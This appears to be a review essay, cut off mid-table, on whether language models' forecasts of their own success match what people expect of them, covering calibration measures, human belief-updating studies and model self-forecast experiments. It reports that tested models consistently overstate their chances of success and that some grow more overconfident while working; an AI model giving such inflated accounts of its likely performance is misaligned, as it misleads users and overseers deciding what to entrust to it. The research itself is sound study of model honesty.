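# Do language models' predictions of their own success match what people expect of them?

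## What is compared, and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a computer system that learns from a great deal of text and then produces text in reply to requests. The same model can draft a letter, translate a contract or solve an equation, so nobody can test it beforehand on every task it might be given. Users therefore guess where it will succeed, mostly from what they have already seen it do. They can also ask the model whether it will succeed. Researchers have mostly studied people's guesses and models' answers separately, but whether the two match matters to anyone deciding which tasks to give a model.

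Suppose a user watches a model solve a calculus problem. She now expects it to manage simple arithmetic, since a person who can integrate a function nearly always can. Before giving it a column of figures, she asks whether it can add them up, and it replies that it is 90% likely to get the total right. Her expectation could easily be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) surveyed how people generalise from one answer to another and reported a similar case. People who saw a correct answer about household spending grew more confident that the model would work out a short sum with brackets. Llama 2, a model from 2023, got the sum wrong even though it had answered the household spending question correctly.

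This section compares four quantities. The first, the *actual success rate*, is the share of attempts at a task that the model gets right. It is a rate because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) ran each of their models five times on every problem, which gave each problem a score of 0, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Five runs give only a coarse estimate, because a model whose true rate is 0.6 will get exactly three right only about 35% of the time. The rate also depends on the model and the wording, and a problem can have one rate in English and another in Swahili.

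*Human expectation* is a person's estimate of the probability that a given model will succeed at a task. Vafa and colleagues call the rule by which people revise this estimate for one question after seeing the model's answer to another the *human generalisation function*. If the user's estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.95 after she sees the model's answer to the calculus question, her *belief update* is +0.15.

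The model's reply of 90% is a *self-forecast*, its estimate of how likely it is to succeed, made before it attempts the task. An *expectation forecast* is its estimate of what people expect it to succeed at. The user would get one by instead asking, "How likely do people think you are to get this right?" No study yet seems to have collected all four quantities for the same questions, so any overall claim about whether they match has to draw on experiments with different people, tasks and models.

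Three questions about these four numbers are easy to confuse. The first is whether the self-forecast is accurate, that is, close to the actual success rate. The second is whether the self-forecast agrees with human expectation. The third is whether the model's expectation forecast is close to what people expect. The answer to any one of these can be yes while the answers to the other two are no, as some invented numbers for the column of figures show.

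| What holds | Actual success rate | Self-forecast | Human expectation | Expectation forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Only agreement | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Only knowledge of what people expect | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose a user expects a model to have a success rate of 0.95, but its actual rate is 0.60. A self-forecast of 0.60 would be useful to her because it would correct her expectation, while a self-forecast of 0.95 would confirm her mistake. A self-forecast can be accurate and also match what people expect only when people are already right about the model, so high agreement counts in the model's favor only once it has been checked against the actual success rate.

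Psychologists who study how people see one another have long separated similar questions. *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions* (Tsankova and Tair, 2021) describes a student, Jane, who leaves her new mentor's office sure that the professor thinks her incompetent, while the professor is thinking how clever she is. Psychologists use "accuracy" for whether the professor is right about Jane, and "meta-accuracy" for whether Jane is right about the professor's opinion. They also separate the part of meta-accuracy that comes from knowing how people in general see someone from the part specific to one observer. Similarly, a model's accurate forecast of what people expect of it might reflect only what people tend to expect of AI systems in general.

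### Before or after the attempt, one question or many

A model makes a self-forecast before it attempts the task. In much of the research on model confidence, the model instead answers first and then estimates whether its answer is right. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call these "in-advance" and "after-the-fact" confidence. Only in-advance confidence can help a user decide whether to hand over a task at all. After-the-fact confidence is harder to interpret because the model can inspect the answer, and a model that knows the subject well can spot a wrong answer whoever wrote it. For this reason, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, removed the answer in some of their tests, so that the predicting model was given only the question.

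A model's prediction before a task and its estimate afterwards can differ in accuracy. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 guess what 20 hand-drawn sketches depicted, and repeated the game 30 times. On average, ChatGPT predicted 13.23 correct guesses after a short practice round, made 12.50, and afterwards estimated that it had made 16.07. Human players predicted 13.10, made 12.38 and afterwards estimated 12.87, so their estimates became more accurate after playing, while ChatGPT's became less accurate. In a later trivia study by the same team, however, two Claude models judged their scores more accurately afterwards than before.

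A model that reasons at length before replying can solve a short problem in its hidden working before it states its forecast, which is then no longer a prediction. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero in their tests on short programming tasks. The models were therefore tested without an ability that users would normally leave switched on, which the team lists as a significant limitation.

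Forecasts also differ in how much they cover. Barkan and colleagues asked for a separate probability for each of 1,140 Python tasks, whereas ChatGPT's forecast of 13.23 covers a whole set of drawings. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked for forecasts about kinds of situation, such as how often a model will abandon a correct answer in a given academic subject when the user pushes back. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had people guess how many of twelve trivia questions an AI system got right.

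Comparing human expectations with a model's self-forecasts requires both to be at the same level, either the total score or individual questions. A model may correctly forecast a score of 14 out of 20 but fail to predict which six questions it will miss. It may also rank the 20 questions perfectly from most to least likely to be answered correctly and still be far off on the total. A person's guess of nine out of twelve converts to an average of 0.75 per question, but that average doesn't show which questions the person doubted.

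### Measures of accuracy and agreement

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates. Suppose a model states a 0.9 probability of success on each of ten questions and gets seven right, then states 0.3 on each of ten others and gets five right. In each group, the stated probability differs from the success rate by 0.2. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands by stated probability and averages the bands' gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band, which gives 0.2 here.

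*Overconfidence* is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. For the same twenty questions it is zero, because the forecasts average 0.6 and the model got twelve right. The forecasts were too high for one group of questions and too low for the other, and the errors cancelled. A model can therefore show no overconfidence even when nearly all its forecasts are wrong.

Good calibration does not require telling easy questions from hard ones. As Paganelli and colleagues point out, a forecaster that gives the overall success rate for every question may be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. The ability to separate successes from failures is called *discrimination*, and researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success received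 the higher forecast. The formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as half.

Suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on four questions as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and answers only the first and third correctly. Matching each success with each failure gives four pairs. The success has the higher forecast in every pair except the one that matches the success at 0.7 with the failure at 0.8, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. A model that gave every question the same forecast would tie on every pair and score 0.5, which is chance level. A model that gave every success a higher forecast than every failure would score 1.

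The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower is better. For the four questions, the squared distances are 0.01, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.275. A constant forecast of 0.5, which has no discrimination, would have scored 0.25. The model has some discrimination but scores worse because its forecasts are too high. Subtracting 0.25 from each forecast lowers the Brier score to about 0.21 and leaves AUROC unchanged.

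Recent models show the same split between ranking and probability accuracy on real data. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked supported scientific hypotheses above unsupported ones with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always states the base rate. The models were judging hypotheses rather than their own success, but AUROC and Brier scores are calculated the same way for both.

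The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has the best expected score, 0.24, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.33. A single Brier score doesn't show how much of the error comes from poor calibration and how much from poor discrimination, so *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) splits it into parts. For the twenty questions above, the score is 0.27, which is 0.04 for poor calibration, minus 0.01 for the little discrimination there is, plus 0.24 that any forecaster would face at a success rate of 60%.

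All these measures compare forecasts with outcomes. Self-forecasts and human expectations are both forecasts, and *rank correlation* is a useful way to compare them. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the forecasts. For example, people might expect a model to succeed at arithmetic with probability 0.95, algebra 0.85, calculus 0.60 and topology 0.30, while the model's own forecasts are 0.70, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40. The two orders are the same except that arithmetic and algebra are swapped. Spearman's formula sums the squared differences in rank, which gives 2 here, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15), or 0.8.

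That correlation would stay at 0.8 if every self-forecast dropped by 0.3, so the difference in level has to be measured separately. Here, the self-forecasts are 0.075 lower on average. Blandfort and Pawar also report both a correlation and an average signed error when they compare predictions with behaviour. They use Pearson correlation, with rank correlation as a check.

A high correlation between self-forecasts and human expectation can arise simply because both follow how hard the question looks. *Item response theory*, a method that test designers use to score exams, helps identify what a forecast could capture beyond that. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) writes this probability as a logistic function of that difference.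 The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and about 0.73 when ability is one unit higher. Kelly and colleagues apply the same idea to people's guesses, to estimate the ability they perceive in an AI system and the difficulty they think it faces. But a single difficulty scale implies that all language models find the same questions hard and differ only in ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for the fit between a particular model and a particular question, because models differ systematically in which questions favour them. An extreme case is a model that does calculus but fails at sums. A self-forecast would add the most by predicting this fit, which nobody can infer from a question's general difficulty.

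### The views at issue

Self-forecasts may carry useful information about a model's success. Barkan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would pass and which they would fail, although all were overconfident. Better than chance is a weak standard, and an outside observer reading the same task might meet it too.

On a more sceptical view, self-forecasts mostly repeat what any reader of the question could guess, and models have little privileged knowledge, meaning information about their own success that such a reader lacks. Xiao and colleagues found that a model generally predicts the correctness of its own answers no better than an unrelated model does. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar result for behaviour more broadly.

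Vafa and colleagues put forward a third position, which is about the models' abilities. In their view, developers should build models that succeed where people expect them to, so that users who generalise from a few answers seldom go wrong.

These views are interpretations of research findings, and one author may support more than one. For example, Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that models' ratings of their own effort and ability help predict failure, but leave open whether those ratings reflect real self-monitoring. The argument for building models around people's expectations is about where models succeed, so a researcher can accept it whatever she thinks of models' predictions of their own success.

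## How people judge where a model will succeed

Vafa and colleagues measured people's expectations by asking each respondent to read a question and estimate the chance that a large language model would answer it correctly. Respondents then saw a different question and a model's answer to it. They could then revise their original estimate, and any revision counted as a belief update.

Respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each passed two comprehension checks, judged 15 pairs of questions and earned $2.50 for about 12 minutes' work. The team told them that the answers came from a language model but didn't name one, so respondents had to rely on their own idea of a typical language model. The questions came from MMLU, a test for language models that spans 57 subjects from mathematics to law, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult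 for them. The team dropped six BIG-Bench tasks that they thought people would struggle to understand, along with every question longer than 750 characters. That left 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Each question had a single correct answer, so the survey didn't cover open-ended work such as drafting a letter.

### Which answers change people's minds

These questions form more than 130 million possible pairs, but most are uninformative about how people generalise. In a pilot, Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, and for most pairs respondents gave the same estimate before and after seeing the model's answer. The researchers therefore call the human generalisation function *sparse*.

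The team ran the survey in seven stages to find the pairs that do change people's estimates. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of BERT's ranking and the rest from lower down, to include updates that BERT had failed to predict. The seven stages yielded 18,480 examples, and a last round added 492 pairs for testing, with at least eight respondents for each, for a total of 18,972. The data set contains many belief updates because the team selected for them, so it doesn't show how often users change their minds in ordinary use.

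People tend to update when the two questions seem related. BERT, trained on the survey, predicts a high chance of an update when a model gets a chemistry question wrong and the other question is about metabolism, but a low chance when a model gets a question about a television sitcom right and the other question is basic arithmetic. On the test pairs, a regression that used only whether the model's answer was right predicted updates with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which was given the text of the questions, reached 0.81.

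Whether two questions shared a task mattered much more after a right answer than after a wrong one. The same regression had an AUROC of 0.68 on pairs where the model had answered correctly, but only 0.56, not far above chance, where it hadn't. Perhaps people take a right answer as evidence about its subject and a wrong one as evidence about the model as a whole. This is weak evidence, though, because the test set is small and the team picked it from the two extremes of BERT's ranking.

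People also change their estimates more often after seeing a language model fail than after seeing it succeed. To measure the difference, the team drew 10,000 random pairs and used BERT, trained on the survey, to predict the chance of an update twice for each pair, once as if the language model had answered correctly and once as if it had not. The average predicted chance was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The team saw the same pattern in the actual survey responses. The predictions don't measure how far estimates moved.

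High starting expectations could explain some of this gap. Someone who already gives a model a 90% chance can raise that estimate by at most 10 percentage points after a success, but can lower it much further after a failure. How hard the question looks also seems to matter. In one of the team's examples, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change expectations for a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent explained their estimate by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." But some people reasoned differently than they would about a person. Another respondent expected failure on two questions because anyone could look up the answers online.

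In a small test, Vafa and colleagues also found that this way of generalising predicted people's performance better than models'. They used two tasks, high school chemistry and short logic puzzles, and told respondents that the answers came from either humans or AI systems without revealing which. Humans were right more often than models when respondents put the chance of a correct answer at 70% or more, and wrong more often than models when respondents put it at 30% or less. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the team calls for a broader study.

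### Why an easy failure tells people so much

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain reactions like these with the *ability model*. They suppose that people think roughly as in the Rasch model, which gives each solver one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. As tasks get harder, everyone's success rate falls, but by a smaller proportion for strong solvers than for weak ones. Everyone's failure rate falls as tasks get easier, and it falls by a larger proportion for strong solvers.

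In an invented example that fits the Rasch model, a strong solver gets easy questions right 98% of the time, medium ones 88% and hard ones 50%. A weak solver gets them right 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. An observer who has no idea which solver she is watching sees a single answer, then updates by Bayes' rule, weighting each possibility by how often it would produce what she saw.

| What the observer sees | How often the strong solver does this | How often the weak solver does this | Chance that this is the strong solver | Expectation for the medium question |
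|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Success on the easy question | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Success on the hard question | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Failure on the easy question | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Failure on the hard question | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

She learns little from a success on an easy task or a failure on a hard one, because both solvers produce these often. She learns most from a failure on an easy task, which is six times as common with the weak solver, and from a success on a hard task, which is about four times as common with the strong one.

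This reasoning is sound as long as the observer knows which questions are hard for the solver, as she usually does when the solver is a person. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that when the solver is an AI system, she relies at least partly on what is hard for people. In their formula, perceived difficulty equals λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the degree of *human projection*. They derive the formula from an observer who starts by assuming that AI systems struggle where people do, then corrects this assumption with a noisy impression of where AI systems actually struggle. The noisier her impression, the closer λ is to 1. Another of their experiments suggests that presenting an AI system as human-like strengthens projection.

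Dreyfuss and Raux leave open whether projection is an error. A user who knows almost nothing about how a model works needs a starting point, and human performance is what she knows best. If she ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately, she would end up with fewer false beliefs but might take much longer to form any useful ones.

The ability model, which treats ability as specific to a domain, may also explain why so few random pairs changed anyone's mind in the Vafa survey. If people think mathematical ability is closely linked to ability in physics but nearly separate from literary ability, then seeing a language model solve an integral correctly should raise their expectations of it in mechanics but not in poetry.

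### Expectations of ChatGPT in school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which an AI system's success had little to do with how hard people found them. They took 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of online participants who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems. It failed roughly a fifth at every level of difficulty, and difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

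They then had 911 people predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others predict that of a randomly chosen participant. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Each person solved ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the chosen participant had got each one right. People could earn a small bonus for accurate predictions. Solving a problem gives a person a fresh sense of how hard it is, so difficulty may have influenced these predictions more than it would influence those of a user who gives ChatGPT a problem without trying it first.

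Both groups expected less success on problems that more humans failed. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the human failure rate, the average expectation dropped by about 6.5 percentage points for a human solver and 3.2 for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate was close to 80% on both. Their average expectation, also 80%, nearly matched ChatGPT's overall score because they overestimated it on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest.

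The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people. This may be because people are partly aware that difficulty works differently for machines, but Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may just think machines are better at mathematics. When Dreyfuss and Raux kept only the most optimistic tenth of those predicting human performance, the slope was −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT. This comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who give high numbers to everything will have a flatter slope whatever they believe about difficulty.

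Problem difficulty explained about 12% of the variation in participants' expectations of ChatGPT, compared with 39% for human solvers. Allowing each participant a personal baseline raised the figure for ChatGPT to 44%, so expectations depended more on who was predicting than on how hard the problem was. A model's prediction of its own success could therefore match the average person's expectation for a problem and still be far from what most individual users expect.

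Dreyfuss and Raux also measured belief updates, in much the same way as the Vafa survey. Participants stated an expectation for a hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem that was among either the easiest or the hardest, and then stated their expectation again. As the ability model predicts, successes on hard problems raised expectations more than successes on easy ones, and failures on easy problems lowered them more than failures on hard ones. The fitted slopes imply that a success on a problem that 80% of people fail raises expectations by about 11 points more than a success on one that 10% fail. A failure on the easier of these two problems lowers expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on the harder one.

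Difficulty may have mattered less after failures because people also generalise directly between tasks that look alike. The problems for which participants revised their expectations were all hard. Failing an easy problem suggests low ability, but participants may have considered it less relevant to a hard problem than failing another hard one.

The results about ChatGPT are more dated than the results about people. Dreyfuss and Raux warn that their figures for ChatGPT do not describe the best models. A current model would probably solve nearly all 414 problems. If people still had the expectations they reported in 2023, they would be slightly too pessimistic about the easiest problems and far too pessimistic about the hardest. People could still lower their expectations as problems get harder for humans, even though the size and direction of their errors had changed.

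### Mistakes that no person would make

People also judge an AI system by how human its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting advice website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and displays its answer, which the website's staff have checked. When Dewey fails, it gives a sound answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps her, but a distracted person might well make the first mistake, and hardly anyone would make the second.

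Dreyfuss and Raux assembled five pairs of failed answers from real conversations. In each pair, the two users had asked the same thing in different words, and parents rated the two answers as equally useless. Parents also estimated how likely a reasonable human was to misunderstand the question in the same way, and these estimates differed sharply between the two answers. In the main experiment, 905 current or expectant parents each read three useful answers and then two failed ones. Of these parents, 451 saw failed answers that a reasonable human might have given, and the other 454 saw the stranger ones.

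Among participants who saw the stranger failures, estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80% further than in the other group, and trust in it fell 75% further. At the end, everyone chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a large collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the stranger failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the evidence for a lasting change in behaviour is much weaker than the evidence for a change in expectations.

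Whether the participants were wrong to react this way depends on why Dewey fails. A human adviser who answers a question about car seats by talking about baby food has probably not understood anything, and would be little use on other questions. Dewey fails because it relies on a computed measure of similarity between texts, which can rank two questions as close when no human reader would. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange failure is therefore much weaker evidence about Dewey than it would be about a person, and they note that users found most of its answers very useful. Chatbots that compose their own answers fail for other reasons, so their odd mistakes might be more informative.

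### One general ability or several

The ability model does not specify where people draw the boundaries between domains. Kelly and colleagues investigated this in January 2023 with 203 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

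Workers who received no feedback expected an AI system to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of twelve on average, and another person to beat it by 0.8. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after 16 sets workers still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than people matched to them for accuracy on each topic.

To find out how many abilities the workers had in mind, the team fitted two item response theory models to their estimates, one with a single perceived ability and one with a separate ability for each of the four topics, which were allowed to be correlated. The four-ability model better predicted estimates that the team had held back, so workers did notice strengths and weaknesses. However, they treated an AI system's abilities as much more closely linked than a person's, although the true correlations were similar for both. After the first round of feedback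 on the less accurate AI systems, workers lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four topics, even in mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

This seems to conflict with the Vafa survey, in which most answers did not change people's expectations about other questions. The amount of evidence may explain the difference. Survey respondents saw one answer, while Kelly's workers had seen scores covering 48 questions by the end of the first round. If people believe two abilities are weakly linked, one answer may be too little to change their expectations, but scores on 48 questions may be enough.

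The workers' own experience also affected their estimates less when they judged an AI system. Workers who thought they had done badly on a set gave lower estimates for another person, but estimates for an AI system stayed about the same however well workers thought they had done. This is consistent with the shallower slope for ChatGPT in school mathematics. However, these results come from a single task, carried out when ChatGPT was about two months old. The AI systems in the experiment were weaker models that few workers could have known.

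### Newer models and longer experience

Nobody seems to have repeated the Vafa survey with newer models, though Vafa and colleagues recommended collecting new examples over time. They expected that the human generalisation function might change as people came to understand models better. Research from 2025 and 2026 has looked at related questions instead.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-4o, but had people predict its choices rather than its success. In January 2025, 300 participants made nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Participants gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what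 GPT-4o chose. Predictions also followed each participant's own preferences. For example, more generous participants expected GPT-4o to be more generous. In a second experiment in September 2025, people projected their own choices onto other people to a similar degree.

Participants with more experience of generative AI projected their own choices onto GPT-4o about as much as the others did, and their predictions were no more accurate. No choice in these problems is correct for everyone, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about when people expect a model to succeed. Still, it doesn't support the idea that familiarity with AI systems is enough to correct people's beliefs about them.

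*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines people who see many results instead of one. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the system's answers to set its accuracy on each task. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants saw the system's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct and then estimated how likely the system was to be right in future.

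Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next, even though the system's accuracy on one task did not carry over to the next. A participant who finished one task with an expectation 10 points higher than someone else's began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants adjusted their expectations in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. This gives some reason to doubt a suggestion that Vafa and colleagues made but did not test, that expectations after several answers might be worked out by combining single-answer updates with Bayes' rule.

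Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the average combined two kinds of response. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the participant's stated expectation did not change. When it did change, it moved by close to the Bayesian amount, with a slope of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.49 across all trials. The team acknowledges that looking only at the reports that changed makes people seem more responsive, so 0.95 is not an estimate of how fast people learn.

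Respondents in the Vafa survey often left an estimate unchanged when the two questions had little to do with each other. In the simulated tasks, two-thirds of reports stayed the same even though the feedback concerned the same task participants were judging. A person may leave a report unchanged because she has learned nothing, because she rounds to the nearest ten, or because a small change doesn't seem worth reporting. Some of the unchanged estimates in the Vafa survey may therefore hide small updates, and people may see weak links between questions that appear unrelated in the survey data.

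Failures also had a greater effect than successes in the simulated tasks. Participants were somewhat more likely to change their report after a failure than after a success, even when Biswas and colleagues controlled for how far the result was from what the participant expected. Surprise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference, although participants who were already near 100% had little room to raise their report after a success.

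Participants with greater AI literacy began with higher expectations of the system's accuracy, but literacy did not predict whose expectations would stay flat despite feedback. Participants who reported the same expectation in all 30 trials stayed about 30 points away from the system's true accuracy, while the others reduced their error from about 31 points to 21. This learning took place within a single short session, with a system whose accuracy on each task never changed. Users of real models also have to adjust to new versions, and none of these experiments followed the same people from an older model to a newer one.

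## The view that a model's forecasts carry useful information about its success

People base their expectations of a model on what they have seen it do and on what they find hard themselves. The model's own forecasts could add useful information even if they were badly calibrated. Suppose a model completes only half of its tasks, but forecasts a 95% chance of success for most of the tasks it will complete and 80% for most of those it will fail. A user who trusts these numbers will hand over every task. If she has noticed that the forecasts are too high, she can hand over only the tasks above 90% and avoid most of the failures. The case for self-forecasts therefore rests mainly on discrimination, which is how well they separate the tasks a model will complete from those it will fail, since users or developers may be able to correct overconfidence.

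### Training a model to predict whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early test from Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The training target was the share of a model's own sampled answers that were right. An extra output layer returned the estimate as soon as the question ended, before the model had written anything. P(IK) therefore reflects information in the model's internal state, which may differ from what the model would tell a user who asked.

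After training only on trivia, the models could also distinguish, to some extent, the arithmetic problems, Python functions and story endings they would get right from those they would get wrong, but their probabilities for these unfamiliar tasks were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also responded to context. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a relevant article before the question. Correct hints raised it for mathematics problems, even though the models had trained only on questions without added context. An estimate based only on how obscure a question sounds would not have changed. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge, though, that P(IK) may partly reflect how hard a question is in general.

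### Forecasts for short programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models with no special training to forecast their success as a number. In the first experiment, on 1,140 Python tasks, they told each model not to solve the task, warned it that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and asked it to reply with only a percentage. The model attempted the task in a separate request.

All the models were overconfident, and most predicted their own success better than chance, but more capable GPT and Llama models did not forecast better than weaker ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC tended to rise. However, most Claude models had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models, and the newest Claude models in the comparison were from 2025.

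### Contracts that cost money to fail

In the second experiment, each model played a contractor who was offered nine programming tasks, one after another. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The model learned the result before the next offer, and Barkan and colleagues instructed it to treat an earlier failure as a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

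Because each task had an even chance of being solvable, a model would break even on average if it accepted every contract, declined them all or decided by tossing a coin. The expected profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts. A model that accepts 90% of the solvable tasks and 50% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract on average. A model with perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents.

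Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Their AUROCs improved only slightly, and most of the extra profit came from declining more offers. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted roughly half of its offers, which is the ideal share. Declining more offers raises profit only if a model can already partly tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, because a model that declines at random still breaks even. The higher profits are therefore good evidence that the models had useful information from the start but had been too optimistic to use it. GPT-4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout, and its profit stayed near zero.

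No model lost its overconfidence entirely. On the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. The team wanted every model to have the same odds, so it used only the 271 tasks that all the models in the original line-up had solved and the 193 that all of them had failed. It left out the other 676, on which the models' results differed. A contractor could therefore do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general.

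### Whether models act on their forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on the forecasts they give when asked. For each model, they looked for a threshold forecast above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. This threshold, which could vary with the model's winnings so far, accounted for nearly all the decisions.

The models were also risk-averse, meaning they accepted only at better than even odds. To measure this, the team assumed that accepting and declining are equally attractive at the threshold, so that p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w), where p is the threshold probability of success, w is the model's winnings and u(w) is the value of those winnings to the model. If a model with no winnings needs a 70% chance of success before it accepts, losing a dollar lowers u about 2.3 times as much as gaining a dollar raises it.

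The team describes the decisions as approximately rational, partly because every model placed a higher value on more money. But the equation guarantees this for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, so the evidence for rationality is how consistently models kept to a threshold. A model that accepts nearly every contract can easily appear consistent. Models also stated their forecast and decision in the same reply, which may have led them to make the two match. Still, the results suggest that models decided badly mainly because their forecasts were too high.

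*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on some of the most advanced models, also found that these models can base decisions on how confident they are in their own knowledge. How well they did so depended on whether a question tested facts or reasoning and whether it was multiple-choice.

### Forecasts for long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models must fix faults in existing software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a forecast after each one, so even its first forecast came after it had started work on the problem.

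For most of the ten models, forecasts did not improve as the model became familiar with a problem, though the team had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten, all from OpenAI, AUROC was significantly higher after the model submitted its solution than at the first step.

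The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose and then fell below their starting values. Their forecasts climbed quickly on problems they eventually fixed and slowly on problems they didn't, so the gap between the two groups widened and then narrowed. A supervisor who looked only at the last forecast before submission would have missed the point when the forecasts were most informative. Several Sonnet models distinguished successes from failures better again when the team asked them to reflect on the finished work.

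Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested newer models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer's terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, with two much smaller models. Each model read the task description and forecast its chance of success before acting. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points on two sets of tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, followed by further results for TBLite.

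| Model | Overconfidence, TBLite | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Success rate, TBLite | Brier score, TBLite | Brier score if it always stated its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 | 72.8% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
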